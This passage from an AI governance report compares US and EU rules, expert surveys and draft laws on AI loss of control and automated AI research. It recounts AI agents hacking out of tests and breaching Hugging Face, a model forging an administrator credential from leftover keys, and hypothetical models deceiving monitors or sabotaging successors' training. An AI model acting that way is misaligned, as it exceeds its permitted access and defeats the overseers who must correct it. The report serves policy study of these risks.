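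The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" by what an AI system does, and any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough. These include subverting a shutdown mechanism, pursuing unintended goals, changing safety rules without authorisation and operating beyond its intended scope. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, the day SB 53 became law. It had not passed when AGORA archived its text in February 2026.

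Read literally, the senators' definition covers many ordinary software failures. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 120 words when told to write 100 would count as a loss-of-control scenario. Only the last of the seven kinds mentions harm to humanity. The definition would cover all of Apollo Research's severity scale, as well as some events too trivial to appear on it.

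The breadth of the definition would matter less than it seems, because the definition doesn't determine which models a company may release. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior" and attempts at either. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and releasing a model without taking part would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part could release its model whatever the results.

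A wide definition is appropriate for collecting data, since minor failures might turn out to predict serious ones. It would be a poor basis for licensing, however, because every model would fail. The senators seem to have intended the data collection to come before any licensing. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the Energy Department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences, based on the test results.

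The bill treats automated AI research more directly than the other texts do. The recommendations would have to analyse "automated AI development capabilities" alongside self-replication and scheming. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence partly by a system's potential to enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. It would make automated research a topic of government study, but would not require developers to slow down because of it.

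### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after the senators introduced their bill, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not just machines far beyond human ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order the same day replacing the older term.

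*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page agreement with four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The agreement names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks. Companies should also ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

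That clause covers one form of loss of control, which several signatories had just experienced. It is narrower than the EU's definition, because a model could resist shutdown or deceive its developer without entering any system it wasn't supposed to. The commitment to monitor alignment might cover those cases. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is broader still. Neither account lists automated AI research among the risks.

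The Accord applies during training, when OpenAI's agents first misbehaved, which is an advantage over rules that start at release. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Who decides, and what follows

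In the American laws, the 2023 order, and the senators' bill, whether a model is covered depends mainly on the amount of computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. None of these texts requires a finding of dangerous autonomy before a model can be regulated. Training compute is a crude measure, but officials can check it before a model exists and without knowing anything about the model's goals. Once a model is covered, the developer or the government has to examine the risk of loss of control.

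| Text | What triggers the main duty | Who decides how dangerous the model is | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A frontier model from a large developer | The developer | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The same | The developer | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer, with a report to the AI Office | Set tiers, assess the four risks and reduce them to an acceptable level |
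| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Computing used in training | The developer at first, with results sent to the government | Report plans, security and test results |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not law in February 2026) | Computing used in training | The Department of Energy, which tests but sets no pass mark | Take part in testing before release |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Training and deploying frontier models | The company, its auditor and a board committee | Fix the problems they identify, with no legal penalty |

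## How heavily safety researchers weigh these hazards

There is only weak survey evidence that AI safety researchers fear loss of control and automated AI research more than weapons. Respondents to some surveys ranked misuse higher, other surveys did not allow a comparison, and none of the main ones asked people to weigh automated AI research as a separate danger. If researchers do hold this ranking, a weapons-focused mandate would leave out the main worries of the people who have studied the subject most.

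### The older surveys

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came closest to testing the ranking directly. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to divide the probability among possible causes. Three of the causes involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and the others were war, deliberate misuse and "other scenarios". The median respondent gave the three wrong-goal scenarios a combined 50%. The medians for war and misuse were each between 10% and 12.5%.

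The menu of options may explain much of this apparent support for the ranking. Three of the six options concerned wrong goals, so a respondent with no opinion who spread the probability evenly would also have given them 50%. Respondents' median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The question also excluded disasters that kill millions of people without ending civilisation, the kind a weapons list is largely meant to prevent.

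*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a much larger and broader sample, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI venues, and most were not safety specialists. Each was asked one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the question about "future AI advances" in general and 10% for the question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

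Those medians cannot both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning control seems to have doubled the estimate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part and objected that the survey speculated about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The doubled estimate suggests he was right about how much the wording matters. The survey also had no matching question about extinction through weapons, so its answers cannot be used to rank the two hazards.

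In another part of the survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, which allows a rough ranking. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73%. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) order the scenarios by extreme concern. Misuse by dangerous groups comes fifth, a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions tenth. AI researchers in general therefore put misuse above loss of control, although the ratings don't separate a scenario's likelihood from its severity.

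In the survey, AI Impacts presented automated AI research as a prediction rather than a danger. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* of October 2025.

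### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave estimates both for a world that carries on as it is and for one that takes pragmatic precautions.

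| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The two highest figures, for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, are practically the same, given their 95% confidence intervals of about 17% to 26% and 15% to 28%. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, self-proliferation and AI development, which belong with loss of control and automated research, but also weapons development and hacking. Misalignment, which is closer to loss of control, scored a little lower than weapons and cyberattacks.

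Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, but all of them could choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. In a sample this size, a five-point gap could be due to chance.

However, the study could not record the main reason for putting loss of control first. Its highest severity category started at a million deaths, so an attack that killed a million people counted the same as human extinction. Its five-year limit also excluded any harm after 2030.

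*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. They scored possible uses of the field's resources from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. The risk of a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, although respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to it.

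These scores measure neglect as well as danger. Someone could consider misaligned AI the worst threat and still think that enough people were working on it. One respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to handle it. A critic complained that the organisers had promoted memos about human takeover beforehand, but an organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Even so, these leaders most wanted to see more work on human takeover, a hazard that involves neither a weapon nor a loss of control.

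### What expert bodies say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, and does not rank the hazards. It reports that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement comes from different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

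The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control in its strict sense. Its evidence stopped in December 2025, before the incidents of the following summer, and its description of agents that lose track of long tasks quickly became dated. Its warning to legislators has held up better: the contributors found it hard to establish when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that mandatory safeguards are justified.

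Other bodies have not ranked these hazards either. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experts have no consensus on how likely loss of control is. It cites a statement by AI company heads and researchers that puts the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but that statement does not compare AI hazards with each other. On 1 July 2026, days before the Hugging Face breach, the UN (2026) released its scientific panel's preliminary report, which warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control. That is true but does little to help rank the hazards, since nobody can guarantee that safeguards against weapons will hold either.

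### The case for putting loss of control first

The argument for prioritizing loss of control depends more on its severity than its likelihood. After a terrible attack, survivors can usually rebuild and change the law, but a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

Suppose that over ten years there is a 2% chance of a weapons attack that kills 10 million people and a 0.1% chance of a loss of control that kills all eight billion. The attack is 20 times as likely, but the expected deaths are 200,000 from the attack and 8 million from the loss of control. Loss of control would have the higher expected deaths at any probability above one in 40,000, even without counting the future generations who would never live. The argument's weakness is that it depends on the probability of something that has never happened, and nobody can tell whether that is one in 1,000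 or one in 100,000. Some engineered pandemics might also be bad enough to end civilisation, which would remove much of the difference in severity.

Automated AI research could also rank high because it brings every other hazard closer and leaves less time to prepare. It may weaken oversight too. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that this is a predictable result of what the companies intend. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Piper expects human researchers to end up reading AI-written reports about experiments that AI systems chose and ran, because humans do not have enough attention to watch them all.

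This is a good reason to treat automated research as more than just another hazard, and the surveys could not capture it because they listed harms separately. But automation can also speed up vaccine development, software repairs and safety research. It makes the world more dangerous only if the dangers grow faster than the defences, which is likely, though not certain, if companies put most of the extra effort into making models more capable.

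### The case for misuse, and for ordinary institutions

People who would rank misuse first can point to better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using AI in their operations, while its evidence for loss of control came mostly from laboratory experiments. The incidents of 2026 have narrowed that gap but not closed it, because none led to a catastrophe.

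Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, reject the idea of a sudden takeover. Their *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a new ability from the products built on it and from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. A hospital, for example, does not let a model run its wards just because it did well on a benchmark. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's essay, they also expect that people and organisations will mostly keep control and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. On this view, the usual institutions have time to adapt.

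The critic replies that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it resembles earlier technologies. This seems right, since a technology can spread slowly and still be hard to control. Slow adoption is least reassuring about automated AI research, because a developer can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, without waiting for a customer, a product or a licence. The worst incidents of 2026 also happened during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for the wider economy, where slow adoption limits how much damage a misbehaving system could do.

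The sceptics showed little sign of having changed their minds by the middle of 2026. On 8 June, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". That was a month before the Hugging Face breach, so it does not show how they viewed the breach. They might well regard one incident as a poor reason to change a worldview. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that people had moved towards their position after being disappointed by a single product, GPT-5. By the same standard, a run of incidents and a doubling in the pace of research at a leading company ought to count for more together than either would alone.

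### People who choose this work

People who think AI might escape human control have a strong reason to work on the problem, and those who find the idea silly will probably do something else, so safety researchers are not a random sample of informed people. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes this point about the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. It also cites a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%.

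Later estimates show a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues report the results in the first four rows below, which come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | The same | 2% |
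| AI experts | The same | 3% |
| 15 general existential-risk experts | The same | 4.75% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The questions differ, and the last is the broadest, so selection does not explain the whole gap between 0.38% and 25%. The leaders also answered more than two years after the AI researchers, when models were far more capable.

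Safety researchers may be right to worry even if worry is what drew them to the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, so some of their calm may come from unfamiliarity. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but the survey cannot show whether thinking about the risks makes people worry or worried people think about them more.

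Selection into the field probably distorts how safety researchers rank the hazards on a regulator's list, as well as their overall level of alarm. A scientist who worries mainly about engineered viruses can go into biosecurity, and one who worries about hackers can work in computer security. AI safety research is the obvious career for someone whose main worry is loss of control, so researchers polled in that field would tend to rank that hazard first even if informed people in general did not. A fairer survey would cover both loss of control and engineered viruses, include both AI safety researchers and biosecurity specialists, and use a scale that distinguished a million deaths from extinction.

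### What weight a legislature should give the ranking

Legislators can list hazards without ranking them, because adding loss of control does not remove biological weapons. They only need to decide whether each hazard is serious enough to include. The surveys are more useful for that decision than for ranking, because even the superforecasters, the least worried group in the table, gave AI about a one in 260 chance of causing extinction this century. Spread evenly over the decades, that is roughly one in 2,000 per decade, about 20 times the level at which loss of control stopped dominating in the example above. The superforecasters' figure covers every way AI could cause extinction, including weapons, but loss of control would need to account for only a twentieth of it to reach that level.

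The order matters more when a regulator divides its staff and budget. For that decision, legislators should give the surveys less weight than the reasons behind them, since outsiders can check a claim about how a model might evade its monitors but not a feeling that the risk is 25%. Legislators also need to know what a regulator could do about each hazard, because a hazard that deserves more worry might still deserve a smaller budget if inspectors had no useful way to spend it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how feasible or effective particular precautions would be.

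The ranking depends partly on value judgments. Researchers know more than legislators about how a model might escape, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a larger chance of a million deaths, or on how much future generations should count. Under Tucker's principles, elected politicians should make those judgments themselves.

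## What a weapons-focused mandate leaves out and what it still catches

In December 2024, the four senators behind the April framework and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a weapons-focused bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the largest models. Developers would have tested their models before release, using a test the office designed. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the results and prohibited the release if it found one of these risks "insufficiently mitigated". Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

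An office with these powers would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach. The breach was a cyberattack, which is on the list, but the office could review a model only when its developer wanted to release it, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the breach. Better drafting could close that gap, but no list of weapons would cover automated AI research that harms nobody.

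### Why defenders prefer a short list

The senators named harms that almost everyone accepts as harms. Their bill cites warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and several other bodies that AI could help people develop these weapons. A senator who thinks AI will never escape human control can still vote to stop a model from helping a terrorist make nerve gas.

As in the April framework, the office would have borrowed staff who already understand these threats. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads knows which questions to ask about a bomb, but no agency has comparable experience with AI systems escaping control.

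Weapons are easier to test for, too. The office would have set a baseline of what a person could do without the model, then measured how much the model added. The other hazards have no similar measure. In comments on a plan for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the plan relied on metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control that did not exist yet. The objection is fair, but the institute also said that evaluation methods and certified assessors were missing, so a regulator confined to weapons would have some of the same trouble.

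Defenders also argue that a short list limits what officials can do. The bill forbade the office from requiring tests for any other risk, made it explain each prohibition, and let developers appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The list limits which subjects officials can raise, but they still have a lot of discretion within each one because they decide what counts as "insufficiently mitigated".

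A mandate with a narrow subject can still give officials very wide discretion. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only cyber abilities. The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models it applies to. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rules for these reviews are secret and that only big companies have read them. A smaller developer cannot tell whether an official has applied a secret threshold correctly.

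The last argument is that a short list can pass. Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent sponsored the bill. The Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* promised industry a "presumption of approval". In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, ARI, an advocacy group that supported the bill, called it a bipartisan launchpad for the next Congress. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Congress in September 2026 as still at an impasse, with Trump opposed to federal legislation. A short list is probably easier to pass than a long one, but so far neither has passed.

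The government body that does test models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a looser list and cannot make anyone cooperate. The government has renamed it to match its new term for AI. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, quotes the same three examples from the announcement of the centre's creation, so neither the new name nor the incidents of 2026 changed them. The words "such as" allow for other risks, and after those incidents the centre could reasonably treat agents that break out of tests as a demonstrable risk.

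### How the bill would have shut other hazards out

If a developer built a model that was no use to terrorists but deceived the people monitoring it, then under the senators' bill the office could miss it at several points.

The test assumes a human wrongdoer. It compares the model with what "a person" could do alone, and the developer passes by showing "sufficient safeguards against producing outputs" that pose a listed risk. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out the ones it doesn't refuse, which do little about a model that misbehaves unprompted. Trump's order makes a similar assumption when it directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face.

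The deceptive model could also have spent a year writing the company's code before the office had any reason to examine the model. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so the company's own use doesn't count. The bill also covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", so an internal model would not be covered at all unless the company's staff count as users.

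Once the developer wanted to release the model, the office could demand any materials it considered necessary for its review, but the review covered only the five listed risks. An official who had heard that the model was deceiving its monitors could ask for the logs of its hacking tests and might find some evidence there. But the developer could refuse to hand over records of how the model behaved as a research assistant, arguing that a weapons review did not need them.

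The list would also have shaped the office's hiring and testing. The bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and authorised $50 million for the office. The head of the office could hire specialists in other relevant fields, but would have had little reason to pay for a test of deception that the office could not require developers to run. If Congress had later added loss of control to the list, the office would have had to build the expertise and tests for it almost from nothing.

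The bill kept the April framework's requirement for reports to Congress on new risks. The first was due within three years, and later ones at least every two years. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the first report could have arrived as late as December 2027, 17 months after the Hugging Face breach. The office would also have had to report on unlisted hazards without clear power to demand evidence of them.

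### Whether weapons limits catch an escape indirectly

Defenders of the short list reasonably reply that a model that escapes human control still needs some means of hurting people. The means that could kill thousands, such as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid, are mostly on the list already. The model would also often need to hack its way out, as agents did in the most realistic replication tests. A regulator that makes developers secure any model with these abilities therefore limits the damage from an escape without having to define loss of control.

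Some of the evidence for this reply comes from critics of the short list. MIRI's first example to the senators of what a model might do by itself was a cyberattack to obtain more resources. The bill would have required security against thieves, which MIRI conceded would also help, at least at first, to stop a model from moving its own weights.

The reply is weaker when a model can do harm without a weapon or hacking. An AI system that runs a power grid with the operator's permission can simply switch the grid off. None of the five entries covers another of MIRI's examples, a model that manipulates the people operating it. A model could also steal a great deal of money through ordinary fraud.

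Safeguards against misuse target users, but the danger may come from the model itself. A developer can deal with a dangerous ability by offering the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 still attacked a real software project during testing by AISI, a government body that is about as well vetted as a user can be.

### What the cyber rating did for Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best test so far of whether a weapons threshold can trigger protection against loss of control. OpenAI's framework has no tracked category for models that escape, so any such protection had to come through its cybersecurity category.

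The evidence for the "Critical" rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

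OpenAI decided that a model this good at hacking needed protection against both malicious users and the model itself "taking unauthorized, misaligned actions." It applied the protection against the model's own actions during development as well as after release. OpenAI had recent reason to worry about such actions, because another internal model from the same family as Astra had found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

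So a cyber threshold led to measures against loss of control. But OpenAI was also responding to the breach itself, and its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September suggest that the cyber finding prompted only some of them.

| Measure | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stop models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The breach |
| Pause some training of the latest models for two weeks | The breach |
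| Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the breach |
| Monitor every other use of tools by Astra | The cyber finding |
| Pause work on Astra that doesn't meet the strictest security rules | The cyber finding |
| Hold back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Monitor Astra for misaligned actions after release | Mainly the cyber finding |

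The cyber finding added real protection, particularly for everyday use of Astra inside the company, but it came after the breach. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level too low to require safeguards during development, and it never published a rating for the research model. The indirect protection was therefore missing in July, when it would have been most useful.

The protection also depended on OpenAI's choice to count the model's own misconduct as a cyber risk. The senators' bill would have made developers follow standards for reducing cyber risks during development and training, but it did not clearly require those standards to cover what a model does unprompted. A regulator could adopt OpenAI's broader reading, but listing "cyber" as a hazard would not guarantee it. No government power brought about the measures, either. A White House official told Axios that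 the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

A future model might also be mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing training runs. It could do a lot of damage to its successors while staying well below the cyber threshold, so the cyber category wouldn't require anyone to monitor it.

### Three cases under two mandates

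Comparing the same cases under two laws makes the differences easier to see. One is the senators' bill, assuming Congress had passed it and the office was fully working. The other is a hypothetical wider law that adds loss of control and automated AI research to the list of hazards, applies from the start of training, and lets the regulator demand internal records and order a pause.

| Case | Law | Does the regulator reach it? | When? | By what power? |
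|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Senators' bill | Barely | Before the tests, if at all | Testing and security standards, backed by fines |
| | Wider law | Yes | Possibly from May | Demand logs, inspect the tests, order a pause |
| A model sabotages its successor's training | Senators' bill | Only by luck | When the developer wants to release the successor | Prohibit release, if the sabotage created a weapons risk |
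| | Wider law | Yes, if someone detects it | While the older model is at work | Check its access, order the developer to retrain the successor |
| A company automates most of its research without incident | Senators' bill | No | Never | None |
| | Wider law | Yes | When automation passes a set level | Require reports and proof of oversight |

The senators' bill gets "barely" for the breach because of one useful provision, under which the office would have set standards for how developers test their models, including ways to reduce cyber risks during development and training. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the bill presumably covered it, and a standard could have required OpenAI to isolate it properly during hacking tests or face fines of up to $1 million a day. But somebody would have had to think of that rule in advance, and it is doubtful that the rule would have applied to the research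 model.

Under the wider law, the regulator could have stepped in when OpenAI's engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic in May. It might have done no better than the engineers, who had the same logs and missed their importance. But Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach, and an inspector could have asked to see those complaints.

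Ordinary law addressed the breach only after it happened. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco under a California law against unauthorised access to computer data. The lawsuit may compensate people and make developers more careful, but it could not have stopped the agents.

Suppose a company asks a model to choose the training data for its successor, and the model sabotages the successor by including examples that teach it to overlook certain kinds of misconduct. The model doesn't have to break into anything, because the company gave it access to the data. Under the bill, the office would first examine the successor when the company wanted to release it. The office's test could cover the kinds of data used in training, so an examiner might happen to find the sabotage. But the office could prohibit the release only if the successor also posed a weapons risk. Otherwise,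 the examiner could mention the problem in the next report to Congress.

The wider law would let the regulator check much earlier which parts of the training process the older model could change and whether a person approved the changes. It could also require the company to keep a record of every change, so investigators could trace a fault to its source. A problem might still go unnoticed, because cleverly chosen bad data may look like an honest mistake and the regulator would depend on much the same imperfect monitoring as the company.

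Uneventful automation is the hardest case for both laws. Under the bill, the office would see only the models that the company chose to release, and would see them late. If a company reached the pace in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, with a new generation every four weeks, it could produce three more generations during a 90-day review, and the office would be examining a model that the company's researchers no longer used.

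A regulator under the wider law could ask how much of the research AI was doing and how well people were checking it. The think tank Institute for Progress similarly wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. But if the regulator found that a company's checks were working and nobody had been hurt, an order to slow down would be hard to defend in court and might let a less careful rival take the lead. The evidence would seem to justify requiring only reports and proof of oversight, at least until the checks began to fail.

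For now, the companies' own promises are the closest thing to federal oversight of this case. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

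### Which gaps come from the list and which from the drafting

The wider law differs from the senators' bill in its timing and powers as well as its list, so comparing the two overstates the weaknesses of a weapons list. A fairer test would keep the bill's five entries and rewrite everything else. The redrafted bill would cover what a model does unprompted and let the office review models and demand internal records during training and internal use.

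That bill would cover the Hugging Face breach about as well as the wider law would, so the original bill's failure there was mostly due to its drafting. The senators had already written part of the remedy. The April framework, in AGORA's copy, would have required developers to notify the regulator before they started training, but the bill would not. Weapons-focused testers can also examine models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. The centre did all this by agreement, but Congress could make it compulsory without adding any hazards to the list.

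The redrafted bill would only partly cover sabotage. The senators never defined "cyber" risk, so an ambitious official might argue that a model secretly altering training code is a cyber threat. A court might agree if the model had bypassed a security control, but would be less likely to if it had merely made bad choices in a job the company had given it.

The US centre's remit includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries but, oddly, not in American systems. A backdoor is a hidden way to make a system misbehave, and a sabotaged successor might well contain one. The centre's staff could presumably use many of the same methods on an American model, so this omission is also just a matter of drafting.

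The bill would not cover automated AI research that proceeds without incident. Such research involves no weapon, attack or victim, so greater powers to investigate weapons risks would not help. The same is true of a model that gains influence over people by lawful persuasion. These gaps exist because the bill lists only weapons, and closing them means adding to its list of hazards.

The US government has already tried a longer list of hazards. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes instructions given in October 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called. The institute was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

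Legislators who wanted to keep a weapons list could cover automated AI research by adding one entry for any AI system that can build another system with a listed ability. This is a good compromise because nobody would have to measure how fast a company is progressing or how much of the progress is due to AI. Testers would still have to decide how much human help the first system could have. The entry would already matter at the leading companies, because their best models have listed abilities and they are using those models to build the next ones. It would miss a company that automated its research and produced only models with no dangerous abilities, but a legislature worried about weapons could probably accept that.

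## Regulating without a closed list of capabilities

Adding entries to a weapons list is one way to regulate loss of control and automated AI research. Legislators could also require developers to show that their systems are safe, or to report what those systems do, without first naming the abilities that make a system dangerous. They could enact reporting duties now. A duty to show safety would give a regulator much more power, but AI lacks some of the checks that limit similar powers in other industries.

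### A duty to make the case for safety

Under a safety-case duty, a developer could not proceed until the regulator accepted its argument that the system is acceptably safe. The law would set the outcome and leave the developer to work out how to prove it. The developer could not ignore a danger just because legislators had never thought of it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) suggests what such an argument might look like for loss of control. It breaks the case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. This structure lets a critic attack a particular claim, which is harder when a report only concludes that a model is safe.

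The regulator would still have to decide what probabilities phrases like "very unlikely" stand for. One route to catastrophe requires hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour and a failure of safeguards. Anthropic considers the misalignment "very unlikely" and the safeguards "somewhat likely" to work. If those phrases mean 1% and 70%, the chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards fail is 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, or 15 times as high.

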